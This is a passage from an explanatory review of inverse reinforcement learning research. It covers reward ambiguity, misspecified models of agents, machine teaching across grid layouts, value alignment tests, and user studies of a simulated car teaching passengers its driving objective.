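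Some ambiguity about the robot's rewards remains however many runs the observer sees. If a third state, C, is behind a door that is locked in both environments, the robot never enters C, so its rewards there could be anything. Villin and colleagues identify potential shaping and unreachable states as the two sources of ambiguity that more runs in the same environment cannot reduce. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this description to continuous states and actions, such as positions and steering angles. A noisy agent tries every action occasionally, so it eventually visits every state it can reach, while a perfect optimiser may never leave one path. But even a noisy agent cannot enter C while the door is locked, so the observer has no evidence for predicting what the robot will do once somebody unlocks the door.

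She may still have to make a decision. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across the reward functions in the consistent set. Suppose an assistant has to choose for the merging car and knows only that one unit of closeness is as bad as 2 to 4 seconds of delay. Merging behind would now delay the car by 3.5 seconds. If the assistant merges in front, the loss is at most equivalent to 0.5 seconds of delay, when the true figure is 4. If it merges behind, the loss could be 1.5 seconds, when the true figure is 2, so merging in front is the robust choice.

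Lazzati and Metelli call the remaining worst-case loss, here 0.5, the *uninformativeness* of the observations for that decision. If it is too high, the observer needs more observations. The actual loss is guaranteed not to exceed this value only if the true reward function is in the consistent set, and whether it is depends on the behavioural model.

### When the behavioural model is wrong

If the behavioural model is wrong, a second environment can make the observer's conclusions worse. Suppose the robot has the tilted reward, and the observer has seen it split its choices evenly while the switch worked, which leaves the tilted reward among her candidates. She then watches it in a second environment, where she believes the switch fails once in a hundred attempts. But a technician has repaired the switch, and the robot knows this, so it splits its choices evenly again. Under her assumptions,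 only the flat reward fits both observations, so she rules out the true reward, and more data will only make her more confident in this mistake.

Observing both environments can also reveal that a model is wrong. If no reward function fits both policies, which Theorem 2 allows, some assumption must be false. In the two-state world, the two environments supply four frequencies for three unknown numbers. This leaves one check, which does not detect the observer's mistake about the repair. Practical methods also tend to return the best-fitting reward even if nothing fits exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for rewards that are linear in known features, the squared error of one common method shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of runs. This holds even if the behavioural model is wrong, but the error is then measured from the best-fitting reward, which may not be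 the agent's own.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistaken assumptions about the agent are tolerable. They cover three common behavioural models: the perfect optimiser, the entropy-regularised agent and the *Boltzmann-rational* agent. The last two use the same formula for choice probabilities, but the Boltzmann-rational agent calculates values as if it would act perfectly from the next step on. The two can therefore prefer different actions. An entropy-regularised traveller, who allows for her own future mistakes, may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, while a Boltzmann-rational traveller ignores the risk of missing a connection.

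A wrong noise parameter does no harm in either noisy model. If the observer thinks that λ is 2 when it is really 1, she reads the split of 73 to 27 as a difference of 2 instead of 1. All her estimates double, so the trade-offs stay the same. Her predictions are also still correct as long as she keeps using the wrong λ. Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only mistake either model is robust to if the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly. If the reward only has to lead to the right optimal policies, the Boltzmann-rational model works for any agent that might take any action but chooses the best ones most often. The perfect-optimiser model isn't robust to any mistake under either standard.

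Mistakes about the dynamics or the discount factor are much more serious. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for functions that rank all policies identically, to 1, for functions that rank them in reverse. They prove that even an arbitrarily small mistake about the dynamics can lead to an error of about 0.5, which they consider very large. The same is true of the discount factor, unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes. They find this surprising because researchers often choose discount factors somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which one produced a given policy.

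Correct assumptions about the training environment do not guarantee transfer either. Skalse and Abate allow rewards to depend on the state that an action leads to, and show that a reward learned under one set of dynamics can then be as wrong as possible under any other. In the two-state world, a robot with a working switch never experiences a failed attempt, so the observer cannot learn from its behaviour how it values failure. If the switch later fails even once in a hundred attempts, a large enough penalty for failure would change everything the robot does. Theorem 2 avoids this problem by assuming that the reward for an action stays the same when its effects change. If the robot instead received its shaping rewards for the state it actually reached, it would keep splitting its choices evenly after the switch broke. The observer would then wrongly infer that its reward was flat, but her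 predictions would still be right as long as the discount factor stayed the same.

These theorems concern worst cases. They show that some reward function leads to a large error, but not how often such errors occur. Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny errors in the observed policy can cause very large errors in the reward, but their proof relies on agents that are almost indifferent between all their options. If such a robot stays 50.01% of the time, a little sampling noise can reverse its apparent preference. Skalse and Abate consider such reward functions unlikely. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong behavioural models can lead to large errors, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. The theorems are therefore a reason to check the discount factor and the dynamics with particular care, but they do not show that inference from a roughly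 correct model usually fails.

### Inferring rationality and reward together

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot infer both an agent's objective and how it makes its choices from its behaviour without further assumptions. They describe an agent as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns reward functions into policies and contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

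For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner may ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. A car that merges behind others may be planning competently with a reward function that penalises closeness. It may also be choosing the worst option under a reward function that rewards closeness, or it may merge behind whatever its reward function is. The behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. Someone who then acts on the agent's behalf risks at least half of the greatest possible regret, whatever policy she chooses.

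Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy. Three absurd pairs need hardly anything more:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that looks only at the next reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does in each state;
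- the same two parts with both signs reversed, so that the planner seeks the lowest reward.

A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd pairs. It also cannot distinguish a sensible pair from one that combines the opposite reward function with a planner that minimises it, because the two descriptions differ only by two minus signs.

A sensible account of a person must be longer because it has to specify their biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include such differences. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their case but don't prove it, partly because nobody has formally defined a sensible account.

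Observing more environments does not necessarily help. A perfect maximiser of a reward function and a perfect minimiser of its negative behave identically in every environment, so no choice of mazes can separate them. This ambiguity is harmless to a passenger who only wants to predict the car. It becomes dangerous when someone uses the reward function without the planner, for example to build a second car that pursues the same goals more competently. The planner that ignores rewards is a problem for the passenger too, because it fits everything the car has done but gives her no basis for predicting what the car will do in a new environment.

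People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals and ways of pursuing them are reasonable, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. They hope that a small set of such assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from data.

An observer may not have to guess a robot's planner, p, because engineers often write it themselves and can state its discount factor, its noise parameter and the dynamics it assumes. Once p is known, the impossibility result no longer applies, because only reward functions for which p(R) matches the observed policy remain candidates. Even if the planner follows no textbook model, a safety inspector with a copy of the software can run it with different candidate rewards in each test environment and discard those that fail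 to reproduce the observed behaviour.

The copy has to include the robot's beliefs about its environment, since these determine its choices. If the robot's map still shows a bridge as open after it closed last week, an inspector who uses the correct map may infer the wrong objective. When a trained neural network produces the robot's behaviour, the engineers may know the training procedure but be unable to identify a separate planner and reward function in the network. Passengers usually have no access to the software, so they have to rely on assumptions about how the robot makes decisions.

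## Grid worlds that differ only in layout

The observers in the maze and switch examples had to search for an unknown objective. A teacher who knows the objective can instead choose the examples a learner sees. The teacher may be a person who wants a robot to learn her objective, or a robot choosing runs that show people its own. In *algorithmic teaching*, also called machine teaching, the teacher computes what a learner would conclude from each possible set of examples and picks the smallest set that leads to the right conclusion.

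Brown and Niekum brought this approach to IRL. Their teacher knows the weights and the best policy for a grid world, and wants to show as few runs as possible. The learner only has to act well, and almost any weights consistent with the full policy lead to the same behaviour. The teacher can therefore stop once her runs rule out all the weights that the full policy would rule out.

### Teaching as a covering problem

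The six-cell grid from section one is small enough to work through. Let w be the reward for a white cell and g the reward for the grey one, with a discount factor of 0.9. From the top right cell, the robot can reach the end cell through the grey cell or go round it through white cells only. It goes round, so

w + 0.9w + 0.9²w + 0.9³w + 0.9⁴w ≥ w + 0.9g + 0.9²w,

which simplifies to g ≤ 2.539w. The robot also heads for the end cell instead of wandering about to collect rewards, so w ≤ 0. If white cells carry a penalty, the penalty for grey is therefore at least about 2.5 times as large. Every other inequality that the policy implies follows from these two, and a run from the top right cell yields both, which is why that run alone is as informative as the full policy.

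For larger grids, Brown and Niekum list all the inequalities that the policy implies and use linear programming to remove the redundant ones. They then work out which of the remaining inequalities each possible run yields. Finding the fewest runs that together yield all of them is the *set cover* problem, which has no known fast method that always finds the minimum. They use the greedy method, which repeatedly adds the run that yields the most missing inequalities.

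The greedy method can use more runs than necessary. Suppose there are six inequalities, and one run yields the first three, another the last three, and a third the middle four. The greedy method starts with the third run and then needs the other two, although those two would have been enough. Brown and Niekum prove that the greedy runs yield at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many inequalities as the best selection of the same size. This guarantee does not limit how many runs the method needs to cover every inequality. The standard bound on that number is weaker and grows with the logarithm of the number of inequalities.

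An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes (2012) chose the runs that removed the most volume from the consistent set, the same measure that Amin and Singh used for mazes. That measure works worst when two actions are equally good. If the teacher demonstrates both, the two inequalities form an equation, so the consistent set becomes flat and has no volume. The method then stops, even if the learner still has no information about the other features.

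Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, using single actions as examples. With its most accurate volume estimates, the older method took nearly three hours per grid and stopped after 8.5 examples on average. The learner chose a wrong action in 19% of states. The set-cover method took about a second and chose 17.2 examples, which brought the error below 1%. A similar number of random examples left the error at 10%.

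A learner can infer more from the same runs if it models them as chosen by a teacher. For each candidate objective, Brown and Niekum's learner compares how informative the runs are with how informative a good teacher's choices would be. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned faster than one that treated the runs as a random sample. The extra inferences are only as reliable as the assumption that the teacher chose the runs this way.

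### What a single layout cannot reveal

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues study how much even a perfect set of runs in one layout can reveal about the reward weights. They consider layouts that share the same features and weights, and look at the differences in feature totals between the runs possible in each layout. If a second layout offers a difference that no combination of differences from the first can reproduce, then some wrong weights fit every possible observation in the first layout but not every possible observation in the second.

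A robot receives a penalty of 1 for each step and 8 for each lava cell it enters, with no discounting. In a layout without lava, the lava penalty never applies, so it affects no comparison between runs. A teacher could demonstrate every best route and rank every pair of runs, and the learner would still not know whether lava is deadly, harmless or desirable. In a second layout, the robot can reach its goal in 4 steps through one lava cell or in 10 steps by a detour that avoids lava. It takes the detour because the total penalty is 10, compared with 12 for the direct route. A learner that had inferred a lava penalty below 6 from the first layout would take the direct route through the lava.

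The proof generalises this example. Take a difference z from the second layout that the first cannot reproduce, here 6 extra steps and one lava cell fewer. Remove the part of z that the first layout can reproduce, which is the steps. What remains is a direction u, here pure lava, that is perpendicular to every difference Δ in the first layout. Moving the true weights w* by any amount ε along u therefore changes no comparison there:

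(w* + εu) · Δ = w* · Δ.

In the second layout, the same change does affect how the two routes compare. The detour scores 2 higher, so the other route becomes better once the lava penalty falls by more than 2.

The theorem guarantees only that the wrong weights misjudge some pair of runs in the second layout. Both might be bad runs that the robot would never choose, in which case the wrong weights would not change its behaviour there. For agents that choose with some randomness, ambiguity is also a matter of degree. Villin and colleagues measure how strongly changing the weights in each direction would affect the agent's behaviour. The observer needs more runs when the effect is weaker.

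A feature can be present in an environment and still be impossible to separate from another. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a robot arm that has to keep away from a laptop but not from the cup beside it. Dragging the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from the cup. All four models tested learned from such corrections to avoid the area where the two objects had stood. When the researchers gave feedback by moving the laptop while the arm repeated the same motion, one model learned roughly the right rule. The other three still failed, two of them by avoiding too wide an area. The researchers generated all the feedback themselves, so it is unclear whether other people would think of moving the laptop.

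A layout can leave a wide range of weights possible even when its runs differ in every feature. Larian and colleagues drew 200 small grids with white and grey cells and computed the set of weights consistent with the best policy in each. Some sets were thin wedges, while others were much larger, typically in grids with more grey cells. Larian and colleagues present this variation as confirmation of the theorem, but much of it may instead arise because demonstrations yield inequalities, which can leave a range of trade-offs possible even when no direction is entirely hidden.

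### Demonstrations and comparisons

The learner in this work can receive four kinds of feedback. A *demonstration* shows an optimal run. A *comparison* shows which of two runs is better, and a *correction* replaces the robot's run with a better one from the same starting point. An *emergency stop* implies that staying put is better than carrying on. If the teacher never makes mistakes, each kind reduces to inequalities like those in section one.

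Demonstrations are the most efficient kind of feedback when the teacher can give only a little. A single demonstration yields an inequality for every action the robot passed up in every state it visited, whereas each piece of any other kind yields only one. Larian and colleagues tested this on one grid with two features, using between 1 and 20 random pieces of feedback. Demonstrations ruled out the most weights at every budget, and the first demonstration accounted for most of the reduction. Comparisons ruled out nearly as many after 15 to 20 pieces. Corrections and stops levelled off with far more weights still possible, because they kept giving similar information.

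With unlimited feedback, comparisons rule out the most candidate objectives. Suppose the lava layout also has a second detour of 14 steps. Demonstrating the 10-step detour shows that a lava cell is at least as bad as 6 steps, but sets no upper limit. A comparison can rank the two routes that the robot would not take. The direct route is as bad as 12 steps, so it ranks above the 14-step detour, which shows that a lava cell is no worse than 10 steps.

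This upper limit makes no difference in the current layout. It matters once somebody closes the short detour, because the robot then has to choose between the lava and the long way round. By comparing two inferior runs, the learner can therefore get information that it would otherwise need another layout to get, but it cannot learn anything about lava by comparing runs in a layout without lava.

### Choosing layouts, then feedback

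Larian and colleagues extend the set-cover method to many layouts with Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT). The teacher first collects every distinct inequality that feedback in any of the training layouts could yield. She then greedily chooses layouts until they can together yield the whole collection. Within those layouts, she greedily chooses pieces of feedback until she has every inequality in the collection. HSCOT prioritises using few layouts over using few pieces of feedback, which makes sense if setting up a layout takes more effort than giving feedback.

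The experiments tested HSCOT on 6-by-6 grids and on lava mazes. The true objective in the lava mazes penalises distance from the goal, stepping on lava, being next to lava and, very slightly, each step. For each domain, 50 layouts were generated, 40 for teaching and 10 held out, and the whole procedure was repeated with 10 random seeds. The learner used a maximum-margin method from Abbeel and Ng. The baseline, uniform teaching, drew the same number of pieces of feedback at random across the layouts.

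The HSCOT learner had no regret in the held-out grids with any kind of feedback, and almost none in the held-out lava mazes. Learners taught uniformly had clearly more regret in both domains. Under uniform teaching in the lava mazes, emergency stops worked better than comparisons because the stops tended to come just before the robot entered lava, while two randomly chosen runs rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

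HSCOT's feedback covered the whole collection of inequalities, and uniform teaching covered only a small fraction. Full coverage is not a surprising result, since the algorithm keeps going until it gets there. The more useful finding is how much random feedback misses. HSCOT also used fewer layouts on average:

| Layouts used | Grids, HSCOT | Grids, uniform | Lava mazes, HSCOT | Lava mazes, uniform |
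|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Most of these differences are small, so HSCOT's advantage must come mainly from which layouts and feedback it picks. Larian and colleagues conclude that choosing layouts well is critical, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the layouts from that of the feedback. They did not test a teacher who picks layouts at random and feedback carefully, or one who picks feedback greedily from all 40 layouts at once. The second teacher would also cover every inequality, though probably with more layouts.

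Emergency stops may be less reliable than the averages suggest. In an appendix that maps all 50 lava mazes, the learner taught with stops has a mean regret of 0.188, while learners taught with the other three kinds of feedback each have zero.

All the learners were simulated, and they knew the features in advance. The good results in held-out layouts also depend on those layouts coming from the same source as the training layouts. If none of the 40 training layouts had contained lava, HSCOT would have covered every available inequality and taught the learners nothing about lava. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback and continuous environments to later work.

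The teacher also has to know the true weights. A robot teaching people its own objective may well know them, but a person teaching a robot usually cannot write hers down. Villin and colleagues avoid this requirement by letting the learner choose the environments, although their learner still needs to know the features. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) addresses the related problem of when to stop collecting demonstrations. Its robot keeps a probability for each candidate objective, uses these probabilities to compute a limit that its regret is very unlikely to exceed, and stops asking for demonstrations once that limit is low enough. In a user study, robots using this method reached the performance levels that people had asked for.

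### Checking an objective instead of learning it

A safety inspector may only need to know whether a robot's objective is acceptable, not what it is. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driving test. The inspector wants a short set of questions that any robot with the wrong objective will fail. She knows her own reward function, and a robot passes if whatever it might do is also optimal under that function. Unlike a teacher, who supplies the answers with the examples, the inspector asks the robot for the answers.

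The test uses the same inequalities as before but makes them strict. Brown and colleagues require w · Δ > 0 whenever Δ compares a best action with a worse one. Otherwise the test would pass the all-zero objective, as well as weights on the edge of the consistent set, which make a wrong action exactly as good as the right one. Any robot that meets the strict condition is safe to pass in that environment, provided it maximises a weighted sum of the same features that the inspector uses. The inspector can read the weights directly if the robot can report them, or ask the robot which of two runs it prefers.

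In one grid, the robot has to cross an island to reach a goal worth 50, with a penalty of 1 for each land cell and 50 for each water cell. Two questions are enough, one to check that the robot would rather go to the goal than walk over more land, and one to check that it would rather walk over land than enter the water. The inspector computes the questions once and can use them for every robot.

If the inspector can only watch what a robot does, and does not assume that it maximises anything, no finite test can establish that it always acts correctly. A robot that makes a random mistake in 1% of its choices would pass 100 independent checks 37% of the time. Brown and colleagues tried several shortcuts for this case. The most accurate one takes the runs that the set-cover method would use for teaching, hides the actions and asks the robot what it would do in each state. This test was almost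 always right, but occasionally passed a bad robot.

These tests apply to a single environment. Brown and colleagues prove that an inspector who can build any environment can cover all environments with the same states and rewards with just two. The proof adapts Amin and Singh's gambles between the best and worst states. Suppose the inspector's own standard value for a state is 0.3, and she will accept an error of 0.01. In the first environment, the robot can stay in that state or take a gamble worth 0.29 to her, and it should stay. In the second, the gamble is worth 0.31, and the robot should take it. She sets up such a pair of gambles for every state at once and looks at the robot's whole policy in each environment.

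Two environments are enough because the inspector only checks values she already has, whereas Amin and Singh's experimenter had to search for them. A robot that passes loses at most 0.2 in any environment with a discount factor of up to 0.9, where the best possible total is 10. A robot that fails may still be good enough, because the test is stricter than it needs to be. The constant reward is a problem here too, because a robot that is indifferent to everything could pass by breaking ties the right way.

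An inspector who can't build such environments can combine the inequalities from the environments she has into a single test, but that test covers only those environments.

She may not be able to state her own reward function either. For this case, Brown and colleagues built tests for a simulated car from a person's answers about which of two drives was better. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every candidate objective correctly, and one of them used only 6 of the original 100 questions. In a pilot study, the researchers answered the questions themselves, and the best test was right 72% of the time on a set of objectives chosen so that roughly half were acceptable. They decided which objectives were acceptable by looking at one drive for each and judging whether it seemed reasonable. They acknowledge that one drive reveals little about how the car would behave in situations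 that a sensible drive rarely reaches.

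## A simulated car that teaches its passengers

The learners in the grid worlds were programs, so a teacher could compute exactly what a learner would conclude from a set of examples. A robot that teaches people its objective has to guess how they learn. Huang and colleagues made several such guesses, used each to choose examples of a simulated car's driving, and tested how well 242 people could then predict what the car would do.

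They imagine a training phase in which new passengers watch the car in a few well-chosen scenes, possibly in a simulator. Without it, passengers learn from whatever traffic the car meets. In *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, the thesis that includes this work, Huang (2019) writes that this might take hours or even days of riding.

In the driving study, the teaching algorithm chooses only the scene, and the car always takes the best trajectory under its own objective. By contrast, *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes earlier work in which a robot arm exaggerated its movement to the right so that people could tell sooner which of two objects it was reaching for.

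### The highway scenes

Every scene has three lanes and two cars. The self-driving car starts in the middle lane, always at the same speed, and has to either merge into the right lane or drive forward. The other car can start in any of the three lanes, at 16 distances (half of them ahead, half behind) and 13 speeds. It then either keeps its speed or changes it in one of 16 ways. This gives 2 × 3 × 16 × 13 × 17 = 21,216 environments, which fall into four classes. In each class, the self-driving car's trajectories follow one of two *strategies*.

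| Class | Scenes | Situation | Strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 3,536 | The car has to move right, and the other car is in the right lane | Speed up and merge in front, or slow down and merge behind |
| Braking | 1,768 | The other car is ahead in the same lane | Stay behind it, or change lanes to pass |
| Tailgating | 1,768 | The other car is behind in the same lane | Speed up, or change lanes |
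| Other | 14,144 | The other car is not in the way | Merge or drive forward, depending on the goal |

The last class contains exactly two thirds of the scenes. These are the equivalents of the empty highway.

The car's objective has five features, all with negative weights:

- closeness to the other car (−64);
- changes of speed, squared (−0.1);
- departure from the starting speed, squared (−1);
- turning (−0.1);
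- distance from the goal (−0.5).

Closeness counts for more when the car is directly ahead of or behind the other car than when it is beside it. The weight of −64 can't be compared directly with the other weights, because closeness is on a different scale from the other four features, which all run from 0 to 1. Huang and her co-authors describe the resulting car as not overly cautious about other cars. This is the only objective they tried to teach.

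### Five models of an imperfect passenger

The teaching algorithm needs a model of what a passenger believes after each example. The modelled passenger knows the five features and considers 1,000 randomly drawn sets of weights, all equally plausible at first. Let w be one of these candidates and w* the true weights. After she has seen trajectories ξ₁ to ξₙ, her belief in w is

P(w | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(ξ₁ | w) · … · P(ξₙ | w).

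P(w) is her initial belief in a candidate, and P(ξ | w) measures how well she thinks a trajectory fits that candidate. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", because the results are scaled so that her beliefs in all the candidates add up to 1. The algorithm picks the scene that would raise her belief in w* the most, adds the car's best trajectory there to the examples, and repeats. It stops after ten scenes, or earlier if no further scene would raise that belief.

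The passenger's inference then depends on P(ξ | w). A perfect reasoner sets this to 1 if ξ is the best possible trajectory under w and to 0 otherwise, so she spreads her belief evenly over the values of w that are consistent with ξ.

This *exact* learner needs only one example. A robot in a grid has a few routes to choose from, so many different weights lead to the same route. The car chooses from a continuous range of trajectories, and a small change in the weights can make it turn a moment earlier or brake slightly harder. The algorithm found a scene in which every wrong candidate would produce a trajectory at least slightly different from the true one. Seeing the car's trajectory in that scene therefore makes her certain of w*.

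The exact learner could also have identified the objective from eight scenes picked at random, so the choice of scenes in this simulator matters mainly for people, who may miss such small differences.

Huang and colleagues therefore modelled *approximate* learners, passengers who compare the trajectory they saw with the best trajectory under each candidate objective and tolerate some distance d between the two. One kind of learner eliminates a candidate if d exceeds a threshold τ. The other multiplies her belief in each candidate by e^(−β·d), so larger distances lower that belief more, but never to zero. The researchers have to choose both τ and β.

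The distance itself can have three meanings:

- *Reward*: how much worse the observed trajectory scores under w than the best one. This describes a passenger who has trouble comparing total scores.
- *Path*: how far apart the two trajectories are on the road, averaged over time. This describes a passenger who cannot distinguish trajectories that look alike.
- *Strategy*: zero if both trajectories follow the same strategy, and infinite otherwise. To this passenger, all merges in front of the other car are the same.

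Down-weighting by reward gives the same model as a version of IRL for noisy agents, although here the robot acts perfectly and the noise is in the observer. With the strategy distance, eliminating and down-weighting are equivalent, so there are five approximate models instead of six.

An invented example shows how they differ. A car merges in front of another, and a passenger considers four objectives that she finds equally likely. One is the true objective. Under the second, the car would also have merged in front, on a path 0.5 metres away on average. Under the third, it would have cut in much more sharply, 2 metres away. Under the fourth, it would have merged behind, 5 metres away. The observed trajectory falls short of the best one by 0.1 points under the second objective, 3 points under the third and 0.1 points under the fourth, for which the two manoeuvres are almost equally good. With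 both τ and β set to 1, the learners end up with these beliefs:

| Learner | True objective | Similar merge | Sharper merge | Merge behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Eliminates by path | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Down-weights by path | 57% | 35% | 8% | under 1% |
| Eliminates by reward | 33% | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| Strategy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |

The learner who judges by reward still thinks the car may prefer to merge behind. The learner who judges by strategy has ruled that out but does not know how sharply the car tends to cut in.

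The researchers did not measure τ and β in people. They assumed that people can learn from examples but need several. They tried powers of ten from 0.00001 to 100,000 and kept the value that led the algorithm to show the largest number of different scenes, provided that the passenger's belief in w* rose by at least 0.1 between the first example and the last. A model that performs badly with real passengers may therefore have the wrong value of τ or β rather than the wrong kind of distance.

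Before involving people, they showed every sequence of examples to every modelled learner. Each learner necessarily did best with the sequence computed for it. The sequences based on path distance also worked fairly well for the other learners, so they are a sensible choice when a teacher is unsure how her students think. A sequence of random scenes taught the approximate learners very little.

### Testing the models on people

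The first experiment recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person saw the examples chosen for one of six learners, one exact and five approximate. At the end, the researchers asked what the car's two possible goals had been, and excluded the 30 people who answered incorrectly. That left 161, or about 27 per group.

After the examples, people saw six test scenes, one for each strategy in the merging, braking and tailgating classes. Each scene showed four possible trajectories, two for each strategy, and people picked the one that best matched the car's driving style. They also rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that each trajectory matched. The researchers made sure the three wrong trajectories scored clearly worse than the right one under the true objective, so that the four would not look too similar.

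The main measure was a *confidence score*, which is a person's confidence in the trajectory they chose, made negative if the choice was wrong. The score runs from −7 to 7. Someone who guesses among all four trajectories with a confidence of 4 will average −2, because three guesses in four are wrong. Someone who always knows the strategy but guesses between its two trajectories will average 0 at any constant confidence. The published charts show the group averages on an axis from −2.5 to 1.5, so even the better groups were a long way from predicting the car reliably.

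Among the approximate models, those based on path distance led to the best scores and those based on reward to the worst. The evidence that the distance measure mattered was only marginal, with a p-value of 0.07. If the measure had no effect, differences at least this large would appear about 7% of the time, and researchers usually look for a figure below 5%. It made no clear difference whether the modelled learner eliminated candidates or down-weighted them.

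Huang and colleagues suggest that people keep a candidate objective in mind when the trajectory they saw looks like one it would produce, and that scores matter less. The strategy models may do worse than the path models because passengers notice how a car carries out a manoeuvre. A car that merges behind another with plenty of room gives a different impression from one that nearly touches the other car's bumper.

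People who saw the examples chosen for a learner who eliminates candidates by path did best, scoring significantly higher than those who saw the single example for the exact learner (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models did not do much better than the exact one. Huang and her co-authors conclude that allowing for imperfect inference helps, provided the model is imperfect in the right way.

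However, the researchers picked the winner after seeing the scores of all five approximate models, then tested it on those same scores. With five candidates, one may come out ahead by luck. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by five, which gives 0.125. This correction is strict, but it shows that the result needs to be confirmed with a new group of people.

The number of examples might also have explained the difference, since the exact model showed one scene and the others showed more. But the researchers found practically no correlation between the number of examples and people's scores (r = 0.03, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one).

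### Chosen scenes against chance encounters

The comparison with the exact model shows which way of choosing examples works better. A manufacturer would first want to know whether choosing them is worth the effort, so the second experiment added a group of people who saw the car in random scenes, as if they had ridden along. The experiment had 33 participants, of whom 28 passed the attention check.

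The random group saw eight scenes, as many as any other group saw. Huang and colleagues chose this number to give the group a fair chance, since most random scenes involve no interaction between the cars. To avoid an unusually lucky or unlucky selection, they generated 1,000 random sequences, ranked them by how much the exact learner would gain from each, and used the one in the middle. This ranking may not have separated the sequences well. The exact learner became certain of the true objective after the sequence they used, and any others that had the same effect would have tied with it.

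People who saw the examples chosen by the path model scored higher than the random group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). People who saw the exact model's single example seemed to do worse than the random group. An example from which a perfect reasoner could infer the car's full objective may be less useful to a person than eight ordinary ones.

The random condition only partly represents real experience. Eight random scenes contain fewer than three informative ones on average, and about half of all such sequences contain no braking scene. A regular passenger would see far more traffic, though without the benefit of seeing the scenes one after another. The comparison therefore covers equally short lessons and does not show whether a lesson works better than a month of commuting. The random condition also draws evenly from the simulated scenes, so the frequency of each situation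 may not match real roads.

### Strategies that people had not seen

None of the models had predicted one pattern in the answers. People did well on a test scene if they had seen the car use the strategy that was correct there. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen no scene of that class. For example, people who had seen the car merge in front but never behind tended to assume that it would always merge in front.

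A perfect reasoner would not make this mistake. She would infer from a merge in front only a limit on how the car trades off closeness against delay, and would know that it may still merge behind where that delays it less. People seem to have assumed that the car habitually merges in front. An example can therefore be mathematically informative and still make a person's predictions worse.

To measure this effect, Huang and colleagues counted the "helpful" examples for each test scene. The count is the number of times a group had seen the correct strategy. If the group had never seen it, the count is minus the number of times they had seen the opposite strategy. For example, a group that had seen two merges in front, none behind, and no braking scenes has a count of 2 for a test where the car merges in front, −2 for a test where it merges behind, and 0 for both braking tests.

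This count correlated strongly with the confidence scores (r = 0.83). Each data point is one group's average score on one test scene. Averaging removes most of the variation between people, so the count would predict a single passenger's answers much less well. The researchers also defined the count after noticing the pattern and then tested it on the same answers, which makes a high correlation more likely. Still, chance could not easily explain a correlation this strong, and the count accounts for the data much better than the number of examples does.

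The pattern also offers another explanation for the first experiment. The exact model's single example can show only one strategy. That example helps with at most one of the six tests, may hurt performance on the test for the opposite strategy, and gives no guidance on the rest. The path model showed more strategies, so its advantage may come partly from this rather than from a better account of how people draw inferences.

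### Adding the missing strategies

The researchers then changed the algorithm so that it would cover all the strategies. It now chooses the scenes that maximise

P(w* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) + ν · (number of strategies shown at least once).

The factor ν is 0 while another scene would noticeably raise the modelled passenger's belief in w*, and 1 after that. The algorithm therefore chooses scenes as before, then adds scenes for the strategies that are still missing. When several scenes would cover the same missing strategy, it picks the one that is most informative under the path model.

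The car still drives optimally in every added scene, so to show both kinds of merge, the algorithm has to find one gap where merging in front is best and another where merging behind is best. Together, the two scenes set an upper and a lower limit on the trade-off, as the gaps of 4 and 2 seconds did for the merging car. If the car's objective were so defensive that it merged behind in every available scene, the algorithm would have no merge in front to show, and a passenger who assumed that the car always merges behind would be right about those scenes.

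A third experiment recruited 63 people and kept 53. One group saw the path model's examples with the missing strategies added. The other saw eight random scenes, one for each strategy, which tests coverage without a model of the passenger. The researchers compared both groups with people from the earlier experiments:

| Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|
| Path model against exact model | 0.025 |
| Path model against random scenes | 0.23 |
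| Random scenes with coverage against random scenes | 0.159 |
| Path model with coverage against random scenes | 0.049 |

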